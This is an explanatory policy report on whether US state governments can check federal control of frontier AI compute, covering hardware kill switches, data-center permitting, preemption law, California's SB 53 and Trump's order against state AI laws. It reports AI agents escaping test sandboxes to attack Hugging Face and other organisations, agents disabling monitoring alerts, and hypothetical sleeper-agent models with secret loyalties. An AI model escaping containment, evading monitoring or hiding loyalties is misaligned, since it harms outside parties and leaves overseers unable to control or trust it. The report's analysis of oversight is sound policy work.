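# Can state governments check national control of frontier AI compute?

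## What it means to hold a key to AI compute, and what American states control

Companies train and run the most capable AI models in data centers that hold hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the largest of these sites draw as much power as a city. These chips and the buildings that house them are frontier compute. Each building stands in a particular state or province, its host state, and normally needs permits from that government and electricity that the same government helps to regulate. The national executive, meaning the president or prime minister and the departments under them, has separate powers over the same compute. In June 2026, for instance, the US executive itself restricted two new models from the developer Anthropic through Commerce Department export controls, then lifted the restriction less than three weeks later with a letter from the commerce secretary, according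 to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

A keyholder is a party whose consent others need before using frontier compute in a given way. An American state would be a keyholder if it could refuse the president the use of machines on its soil and enforce that refusal without the agreement of Congress, a court or the company that owns them. Being able to enforce the refusal alone is a demanding condition. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it while stopping can still change the outcome. It describes a stop authority that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact". The paper mostly concerns AI companies, but its standard applies to governors and utility commissions with little adjustment.

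### Why sole command of AI is a worry

Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of very advanced AI, explains the reason to want keyholders in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Its argument starts from the fact that every government so far, even a dictatorship, has needed other people. Soldiers have to fight, officials have to process the paperwork, and enough of the workforce has to turn up. Any of them can refuse, as various commanders did in South Korea during a constitutional crisis in 2024, an example from Forethought's later piece *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*.

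AI that outperforms top human experts and can run robots and offices without staff would remove this dependence. Forethought describes three ways this could happen.

One is an AI workforce loyal to a single person. For example, a head of state could use his position as commander-in-chief to press for military systems that obey his orders. If developers train the systems to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict, some systems could carry out illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused.

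Secret loyalties are harder to detect. The head of an AI company could tell an obedient AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors until the military is using a system with the same loyalty. Researchers have already built small "sleeper agent" models that hide a goal until they can act on it, although Forethought concedes that today's versions are basic and easy to discover.

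Exclusive access lets a few people outmatch their opponents by using far stronger AI systems than anyone else has for hacking, weapons design or political strategy. They don't need to deploy these systems in the army or the civil service. Officials can demand this access on national security grounds. According to Forethought's later piece, a recent executive order already gives parts of the US government access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

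Forethought says that the three risks depend on AI much more capable than what existed in April 2025, and that the two kinds of loyalty matter only once governments and armies rely on such systems. It argues that these risks could arise but does not estimate how likely they are. It also expects that by 2030 AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system. Data centers matter to this argument because those copies would need frontier compute, a physical input that an outsider might withhold.

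Frontier compute might also be the wrong input to withhold. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions. A ruler whose loyal AI systems already run on the military's own machines would have little need of a commercial data center in Ohio. A veto over frontier compute is therefore most useful while those systems are in training or while the executive still depends on large rented sites.

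Forethought's proposed remedies include audits for secret loyalties, several suppliers for military AI, and wider sharing of the strongest models. It admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these. A president could not easily remove a check held by a governor, because he has no power to dismiss governors.

### Keys inside the chip

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the most literal proposal for keyholders, which they call multiparty control. They describe it as speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios.

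In rough outline, a developer that wanted to start a large training run, or a large job with a finished model, would tell the keyholders what the job is. Each keyholder would then either sign the job with its private cryptographic key or decline to. Chips with modified hardware and software would check the signatures and begin processing only if every keyholder had signed, so any one of them could veto the job. Sastry and colleagues suggest government regulators, independent auditors or an international body as possible keyholders in a domestic scheme. Their list does not include state governments, though the cryptography would allow states to hold keys.

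A precedent for keys to AI compute is the permissive action link, a lock on a nuclear weapon that opens only when more than one authorised person takes part. In the American system, these locks stop subordinates from using a weapon without an order from the president, who has sole authority to give one. They do not constrain the president, as a check on the national executive would have to.

Sastry and colleagues also raise the best objection to their own idea. The idea spreads power, because no lone actor can start a dangerous run, but it could also "concentrate enormous power in the hands of every party" with a veto. Places that give many stakeholders a veto often block useful things, including things the veto was meant to protect. A keyholder also cannot judge a training run without knowing about it, and the developer will regard much of that information as a trade secret. Sastry and colleagues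 suggest that a "zero-knowledge" proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it, might help, and they leave that to future research.

Since 2024, the design of the hardware has advanced more than the design of the institution that would authorise its use. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a fairly complete circuit design. Thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip, and each controls an essential piece of its logic. A block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, who signs it and returns it as a licence. The licence adds to an allowance, each operation reduces it, and when it reaches zero the block halts its piece of the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use under 1% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. Petrie mentions that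 the hardware could enable consensus among several parties, but treats who authorises as out of scope. The licence also covers an amount of computation without describing the job, so a keyholder could halt the chips by withholding licences but couldn't single out one use of them.

Other designs aim to be more selective. Under the design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), authorities could sign particular workloads as safe, and chips could run those without an operating licence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts multiparty control into an agreement among countries that make advanced chips. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that building chips that both block forbidden workloads and resist tampering poses major technical challenges.

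Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms of this sort on a four-step scale and gave multiparty control the lowest grade. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled how to choose the signatories, how to manage the keys, or what the chips should do when a signatory fails to answer. If silence counts as consent, a president could get past a host state's check by acting before the state answers. For on-chip controls that are closer to working, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, then four more years before enough chips carry them. Work that began today would finish between 2032 and 2034.

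The political obstacles to kill switches look larger than the engineering ones. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make companies verify that advanced chips stay in permitted locations. According to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says that it forbids kill switches, but the text it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring one. Even supporters of chip tracking want to distance themselves from kill switches, and Nvidia opposes them outright.

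### Keys outside the chip

A host state can use permits, land-use rules and considerable authority over electricity and water, though it has no cryptographic key. These powers are less precise than a key would be, but they exist now, and the physical characteristics of AI data centers give them some force.

The sites are very hard to hide. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, explains that the chips run so hot that rows of cooling equipment have to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI finds sites through these images and public permits. Construction Dive ranks states by planned data centers with the help of project data drawn partly from state environmental permits. Smaller sites can be missed, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's caution that many sites below 100 megawatts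 could add up to a significant amount of AI compute.

An owner also cannot move a site elsewhere. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, will cost about $32 billion in construction and computing equipment, cover more than 450 soccer fields and use as much electricity as Seattle. Epoch puts construction at around two years, although xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. Still, a company that loses a gigawatt site cannot replace it in the time a political crisis usually lasts.

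Electricity supply limits the choice of location more than anything else. Epoch estimates that American AI data centers will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, and developers have gone to the Midwest and the South largely because gas is plentiful there and the rules are lighter. Many sites burn gas on site, and nearly all keep diesel generators for emergencies. Under the federal Clean Air Act, a facility that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year needs a major permit, and the generators at a gigawatt site could reach that limit within hours. State and local agencies issue most of these permits. Some cooling systems also evaporate large volumes of water, so developers may need approval from whoever allocates water locally. State and local authorities can therefore refuse a project, but a permit requirement restrains a company only if someone enforces it. Epoch mentions that xAI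 may have installed gas turbines before it had the permits for them. The need for enforcement is the biggest difference between a state's keys and cryptographic ones, because a chip without its signature stops automatically.

No single state holds many of these keys. Of the 99 large AI data centers in Epoch AI's database, Texas has 15, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. The five largest by power are in different states (Tennessee, Indiana, Texas, Ohio and Georgia) and serve different companies. Together they account for about 28% of the listed computing power capacity. A governor who closed one would badly hurt one developer but leave the rest of the industry, and the president's access to it, mostly intact.

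### The constitutional ground rules

The US Constitution gives the federal government certain powers and leaves the rest with the states. The largest of the states' powers is the police power, the general authority to make laws for public health, safety and welfare. It allows a city, for example, to refuse to let a factory open on a residential street. According to LegiSource's *Federal Law as Law of the Land*, courts presume that Congress did not mean to displace such laws unless that purpose is clear and manifest.

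The Supremacy Clause limits state control by making valid federal law override state law. In 1824 the Supreme Court used it to strike down a steamboat monopoly that New York had granted, because a rival operator held a federal licence.

When federal law pushes aside state law, lawyers call it preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), a primer by the research staff of Congress, sorts it into kinds, and an AI law could meet any of them:

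- Express preemption, where Congress writes the displacement into a statute. A 1986 immigration act bars most state penalties on employers who hire unauthorised workers.
- Field preemption, where federal rules are so pervasive that they leave no room for state ones. The registration of foreign nationals is an example.
- Impossibility preemption, where nobody could obey both laws. A maker of generic drugs cannot strengthen a warning label under state law if federal law requires it to match the brand-name label.
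- Obstacle preemption, where a state law gets in the way of what Congress was trying to do. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), as Bona Law summarises it, the Court struck down a state penalty on immigrants who worked without authorisation, because it was an obstacle to the system Congress had chosen.

The Arizona case shows that a narrow preemption clause in a federal AI bill may not protect state laws that fall outside it. The clause in the 1986 act covered employers, but Arizona still lost when it punished workers. According to the Congressional Research Service, a court can find implied preemption even when a statute has an express preemption clause.

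Congress can also choose floor preemption, which displaces weaker state laws and lets stronger ones stand. The federal minimum wage works this way, so states may set a higher one. Every form of preemption requires valid federal law, so a president cannot displace state law without authority from a statute or the Constitution.

Two further doctrines concern the governments themselves. The first, anti-commandeering, bars the federal government from ordering state governments to enact or administer a federal program. The Supreme Court applied it in 1997 to a law that required local sheriffs to run background checks on handgun buyers. The doctrine is useful but limited for a state that wants to hold a key to AI compute. The state may keep its own officials from helping, but federal officials can still do the work themselves.

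Under the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity, a state may neither regulate the federal government directly nor discriminate against it or its contractors. The Supreme Court stated this rule in *United States v. Washington* (2022), tracing the doctrine to *McCulloch v. Maryland*, the 1819 case on the Bank of the United States. Washington State had passed a workers' compensation law that applied only to people working for the United States at Hanford, a federal nuclear site, and the Court found that the law singled out the federal government. Congress can waive the immunity, but SCOTUSblog reports that the Court insisted on a clear mandate. How courts apply the rule to companies under federal contract is a large, separate subject.

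Under these doctrines, a state's legal position is strongest when it applies a general law to a private company for ordinary reasons such as clean air or a reliable grid, and weakest when it acts against the federal government as such. A veto over the president's use of AI would do the latter by design, so a state that wanted one would have to find it within a power that exists for some other purpose, or get Congress to grant it.

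### Four questions for every case

A state power can look like a key from a distance and turn out to open very little. Four questions separate the cases.

1. *Does the power reach new construction, a running site, or a particular use of the chips?* Refusing a building permit does nothing about the sites already in operation. Cutting the electricity to a running site works at once, but it stops every customer in the building along with the one the state objects to. Only power over a particular use would match what Sastry and colleagues had in mind, and it requires knowing what the chips are doing. Epoch notes that, once a site is built, outsiders often do not know for sure who is using the compute inside.

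2. *On what lawful grounds may the state exercise it?* An agency can deny an air permit because of what comes out of the turbines. It probably cannot deny one because the governor distrusts the president, and if that is the real reason, the agency should expect a federal court to hear about it.

3. *Who in Washington can undo it, and how fast?* Congress can pass a preemptive statute, which normally takes months and majorities in both houses. A federal agency with existing authority may need only an order, and a judge can suspend a state's decision within days. How long the state has to hold out depends on what it is trying to prevent. Ten days could decide a coup attempt, while a developer can absorb a ten-day interruption to a training run that lasts for months.

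4. *Can the compute go elsewhere?* A model already in use can move easily if there are spare chips. Epoch calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, against roughly ten seconds for a model to write a typical long answer, so users would hardly notice the change of state. Training is stickier. Developers can divide a run among several sites, but Epoch's best guess was that they would mostly keep each run in one place for about two more years, and it was far from certain of that. Its database puts the largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of about 1.48 million H100 chips and the next largest, Abilene, at 1.02 million. A training run that needed all of Colossus 2 would not fit into any other single data center on the list.

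## California's frontier AI law and the state laws that followed it

A state can regulate the companies that develop frontier AI instead of the data centers that house it. California is well placed to do this because some of the largest AI companies, including OpenAI, are there, although none of the five largest data centers in Epoch AI's database is. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States.

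### What SB 53 requires

The act, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to two groups of companies. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Most of the heavier duties fall on this second group. Late amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

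Most of the act depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model also has to do this in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
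- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it responds to incidents. The developer decides what the framework says and picks its own risk thresholds, and the act sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. The developer can change its thresholds if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation credits the act with holding developers to their own commitments but argues that transparency alone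 is insufficient. That seems right, because a company can easily revise a commitment it regrets.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on a new model's intended uses and restrictions before or when it releases the model. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Developers do not need the state's approval to release a model.

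Other reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries could matter a good deal for the dangers that Forethought describes, because a company might use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it to customers.

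*California's SB 53 Passes the Legislature* points out that state officials depend on insiders to find out whether the reports are honest. The act therefore protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for an injunction, which stays in force during an appeal. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

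The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this protection does not cover the outside organisations that evaluate models. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion is too hard to prove, and predicts that companies will interpret the wording narrowly.

A large developer that breaks the act faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company at the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so they must report incidents but face no fine under the act if they don't. The Office of Emergency Services cannot order anyone to stop, and the Institute for Law & AI finds that the office lacks clear powers to make companies change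 their behaviour. The only injunctions in the act protect whistleblowers.

SB 53 also overrides any California city or county rule adopted on or after January 1, 2025 specifically to regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It does not override ordinary zoning rules.

### How the law treats the federal government

The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". The amendments that raised the revenue threshold also added this exemption, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Many of the act's duties depend on the definition, so the exemption has a wide effect. A developer does not have to address the risks of a lawful federal use of its model in its framework or report them to the state. An employee worried about such a use cannot claim that it is a catastrophic risk under the act. Tech Policy Press objects that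 lawful federal activity can still endanger people, and gives atomic bomb tests in Nevada as an example.

On paper, SB 53 still covers unlawful federal activity. But the executive branch will presumably claim that its actions are lawful, and SB 53 gives no state official a way to settle in advance whether they are.

Forethought gives the example of a military AI system that carries out a head of state's illegal orders. The act would probably not treat even this as a catastrophic risk unless the orders involved one of the listed weapons. A human is directing the system, so it is not acting without human oversight, and it is obeying its user, so it has not evaded control. A secret loyalty is a closer fit, because a model that hides from its developer whom it really serves is arguably evading that developer's control.

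Two other provisions limit the act's usefulness as a check on a president. Under one, the act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. A president normally cannot displace state law on his own, but this provision lets a contract override the act, and a federal agency can sign a contract without a new act of Congress. If the contract forbade a developer to share a risk assessment with anyone outside the federal government, the developer would have a good argument for not sending it to California. The word "strictly" should rule out mere inconvenience, but the act does not define it.

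The other provision lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least equivalent. The federal rule does not have to require any report to California. This would spare companies some duplicate paperwork, but a developer that chose the federal route could end up reporting only to the federal government, which the state hoped to check. The office would still decide whether to accept a federal rule, and it must withdraw its acceptance if the rule becomes weaker.

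### The shutdown duty that California dropped

State Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, introduced a bill that would have gone further, SB 1047, in February 2024. According to *California's SB 53 Passes the Legislature*, it would have required developers to adopt specific controls, including the means to shut a model down, and barred them from releasing unreasonably risky models. It also provided for third-party audits. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the tech industry. Newsom then convened an expert group, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. In an analysis, the California State Assembly calls the new law "much narrower than its predecessor".

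SB 1047 would have required the company to work out in advance how to shut down its model. The company would still have controlled the shutdown, but a judge, or an official with the right legal authority, could have ordered it to use that procedure. An order to stop has little effect if nobody at the company can carry it out, and stopping a model can be difficult when copies are running in several data centers, some of them rented.

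SB 53 replaced this with a requirement that large developers explain in their frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A developer can comply without mentioning shutdown. If its framework does include a detailed shutdown procedure and it fails to follow that procedure, the attorney general could seek a penalty.

### New York, Illinois and the turn to auditors

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is a similar disclosure law. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), SB 53 mirrored the version of the RAISE Act then awaiting the governor's decision. Having similar duties in a second state makes it harder for one governor or legislature to end disclosure altogether, but it doesn't give states a different kind of power.

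Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. California's SB 53 does not require independent audits; an earlier version would have required them from 2030, but amendments removed the requirement. Under a law that requires only disclosure, officials mostly see what the company chose to measure, in the company's own words. An auditor can compare the company's safety framework with what its staff actually do.

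California moved back towards auditing in September 2026 with two more laws. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes SB 813 as a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. These laws build up a supply of auditors but don't seem to require frontier developers to hire them, since Newsom's experts were still recommending in November that the state make independent testing mandatory.

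| Measure | Status | Main content | What the state gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Ability to shut a model down; no release of unreasonably risky models | Nothing |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Above 10^26 operations: reports on new models and incidents. With revenue above $500 million: also a safety framework and reports on internal risks | Information, and penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
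| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | Disclosure duties similar to those in SB 53 | Information |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Annual independent audits | An outside check on developers' claims |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | Framework for independent verification organisations | Bodies able to assess models |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Registry and standards for AI auditors | Some control over who audits |

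An auditor who depends on the company for work may not be very independent. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". The article also reports a possible remedy from Newsom's experts, which is to have state officials, rather than the companies, assign auditors to evaluations. Even a fully independent audit only produces findings, so somebody else still needs the authority to act on them.

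### The first year of SB 53

In February 2026, when the law was barely a month old, Wiener said it was too soon to judge whether it worked. The obvious test came in July, when OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, over about two and a half days. Roughly 700 agents took part, according to California's later complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The same month, Anthropic said its Claude models had also broken out of their test environments and got into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

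SB 53 may not have required anyone to report these break-ins. The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, stealing or tampering with a model's weights and losing control of a model, count only if someone is killed or injured. A third, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, requires more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. Nothing made public about Hugging Face suggests harm on that scale.

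That leaves the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether breaking out of a sandbox is deception. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes a later discovery that fits the definition better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

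OpenAI seems to have noticed the gap. In August it asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

No incident report under SB 53 is public, including any on these break-ins, because the act exempts the reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services' first anonymized annual summary is not due until January 1, 2027, though officials may pass individual reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government before then. As of late November 2026, there is no public sign that the attorney general has sued anyone for penalties under the act. Outsiders have no good way to tell how much the state has learned from SB 53 this year.

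### Attorneys general go to court

The states' visible response to the break-ins relied on older laws. On August 24, Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

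California sued OpenAI on November 16. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies intact, and Attorney General Rob Bonta used two of them. He claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance. A violation of SB 53 could conceivably support the first claim, but press accounts of the complaint do not mention an SB 53 violation. Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum, and wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the alleged misconduct. He is also asking for injunctions, the most important remedy for a state that wants to stop a company's conduct.

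The complaint also shows how much a state can learn by investigating. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had counted more than 80 occasions during testing when agents escaped its control. No one has independently confirmed that each of these was an attack. Bonta says the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI responds that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

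Florida went further on September 28, when its attorney general, James Uthmeier, requested a temporary injunction that would forbid OpenAI to develop any AI model without independent third-party safeguards and approval. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes the motion as "answering your cry for help", a jab at OpenAI executives who had called for government action. OpenAI had already voluntarily paused training of its most capable models.

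Florida would stop a training run if a judge granted Uthmeier's request and could enforce it everywhere, but enforcing it outside the state would be difficult. The Florida statute behind the motion allows injunctions effective "throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* casts doubt on whether an order would have force beyond the border. The largest OpenAI site in Epoch AI's data is in Texas. California's courts could enforce an order more easily because OpenAI's managers work there, although the company would surely contest an order from San Francisco that halted machines in Abilene.

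In either state, the attorney general has to persuade a judge first. Private groups can also sue, and on November 12 several safety and consumer organisations sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The right to sue is useful, but it does not make a state a keyholder, because the court decides.

### A proposal for a state shutdown order

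Two days after Bonta filed his suit, Newsom released recommendations that would let state officials order a model halted if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect immediately. The developer could then challenge it and ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed.

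Under this proposal, OpenAI would have to stop until it won in court, whereas now Bonta has to win in court before OpenAI must stop. A judge might intervene after only a few days, but until then the state would need nobody else's consent.

Some of the other recommendations would make such an order more practical. Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, a duty that Newsom vetoed in 2024. They would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors, which would let it limit a particular use of the chips in a way that building permits can't.

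These recommendations are not law. They need the legislature, whose members can introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). The Trump administration, which already discourages state regulation of AI, would probably resist. California also has a financial reason to hesitate. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, has helped turn the state's multibillion-dollar deficit into a surplus. A governor who shut down either company's best model for long would put some of that money at risk.

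The proposal would let California order a developer to stop a dangerous model, probably including one still in training, for as long as the courts allowed. It would do much less to stop a president from using a model against his opponents. The order depends on a catastrophic threat or a loss of human control, and a model that follows the president's instructions is still under human control. The developer might also have no way to turn off a copy that the federal government already had on its own machines.

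## The federal campaign to override state AI laws

A valid federal law could displace California's AI safety laws and the shutdown order that Newsom's experts want to add to them. President Trump and his allies in Congress have been trying to override state AI laws since 2025, but by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a statute to do so.

### The ten-year freeze

The first attempt was a clause in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 budget law that carried much of Trump's agenda. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) explains that Section 43201(c) would have stopped every state and city for ten years from enforcing any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The clause offered no federal rules in their place. The Senate removed it on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1.

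Hung argues that the clause was constitutionally questionable because it blocked state laws whether or not they conflicted with federal law. Congress may preempt state law broadly, so the clause's breadth alone probably did not make it unconstitutional. The lack of any federal rules was a bigger problem. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a preemption clause must give private parties rights or impose duties on them, and that a bare command to state legislatures is unconstitutional commandeering. Supporters could have replied that the freeze gave AI companies a right to be free of the state laws it blocked. No court had to decide the question because the clause never became law.

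The freeze concerned models and systems and did not mention buildings, so states would probably have kept their ordinary zoning powers. But it might have blocked a building permit that depended on what the chips inside would compute.

Republicans were promoting new preemption language by November 2025, Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). They also tried to put it into the annual defence authorisation bill, but that attempt failed too, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026).

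### What Trump ordered

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. An executive order binds the officials who work for the president, but it can't displace a state law by itself because the Supremacy Clause covers only the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties. An agency's regulations can preempt state law if Congress has delegated the power to make them. *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism* (Ko and Stroud, 2026) points out that this order did not formally preempt anything. Trump used it to pressure the states.

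Some of the pressure comes from lawsuits. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register, gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force. Its only job is to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The task force can use that policy to choose which laws to challenge, but a judge will want a stronger legal basis than the president's disapproval before striking one down.

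The order also threatens states' federal funding. Trump gave the commerce secretary 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. As far as federal law allows, states with listed laws would lose their remaining "non-deployment" funds from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment Program, which pays for high-speed internet. These funds are for purposes other than building networks. Federal agencies also had to consider similar conditions on their other discretionary grants. A state that already had a disfavoured law could keep such a grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the money lasted.

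The Supreme Court has partly limited this tactic. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), it held that a funding condition can be unconstitutional when it threatens states' existing money to force them into a program. That case concerned Medicaid, a huge part of every state's budget, and losing leftover broadband money is a much smaller threat. A state would probably do better to argue that Congress set the conditions on the grants and the president may not add his own.

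The Federal Communications Commission was also told to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was told to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws. The disclosure standard would be the more serious threat to SB 53, because a binding regulation can preempt state law. But a court would first have to agree that Congress had given a communications regulator power over AI models.

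### What the White House would leave to host states

Trump also told his advisers to draft a national law for Congress to pass, but the draft was not to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on some subjects. One of these, under Section 8(b)(ii) of the order, was "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms". On its face, this protects the powers that a host state would use to check national control of AI compute.

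However, the protection applies only to the draft legislation. The section that creates the task force has no such exception, so the Justice Department could still sue over a state law on data centers if it found legal grounds. The phrase about permitting reforms also leaves room for a general federal law that, for example, shortened the time a state has to decide on an air permit. Such a law would affect both factories and data centers, and would greatly benefit AI sites with their own gas turbines.

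The advisers' proposals came out on March 20, 2026, as the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The framework has no legal force. It recommends that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but leave alone state zoning laws that decide where AI infrastructure goes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) interprets the framework the same way and notes that many states are considering restrictions on new data centers.

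The framework's exception is narrower than the order's. Zoning applies to new construction, but not to a running site or a particular use of its chips. The White House also wants faster federal permits so that developers can generate their own power on site, which would weaken any state that hoped to use access to the public grid as leverage.

The White House framework would leave states almost no power over what happens inside a data center. The White House argues that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" because it is inherently interstate and bears on foreign policy and national security. This would override SB 53 and, at least for models in training, the proposed shutdown order. States could still apply general laws to AI companies, including those against fraud and those protecting children and consumers, and set rules for their own agencies' use of AI. Ko and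 Stroud add that the framework did not rescind the December order, so the threats to sue and to withhold grants stayed in place.

### The legal theories against state laws

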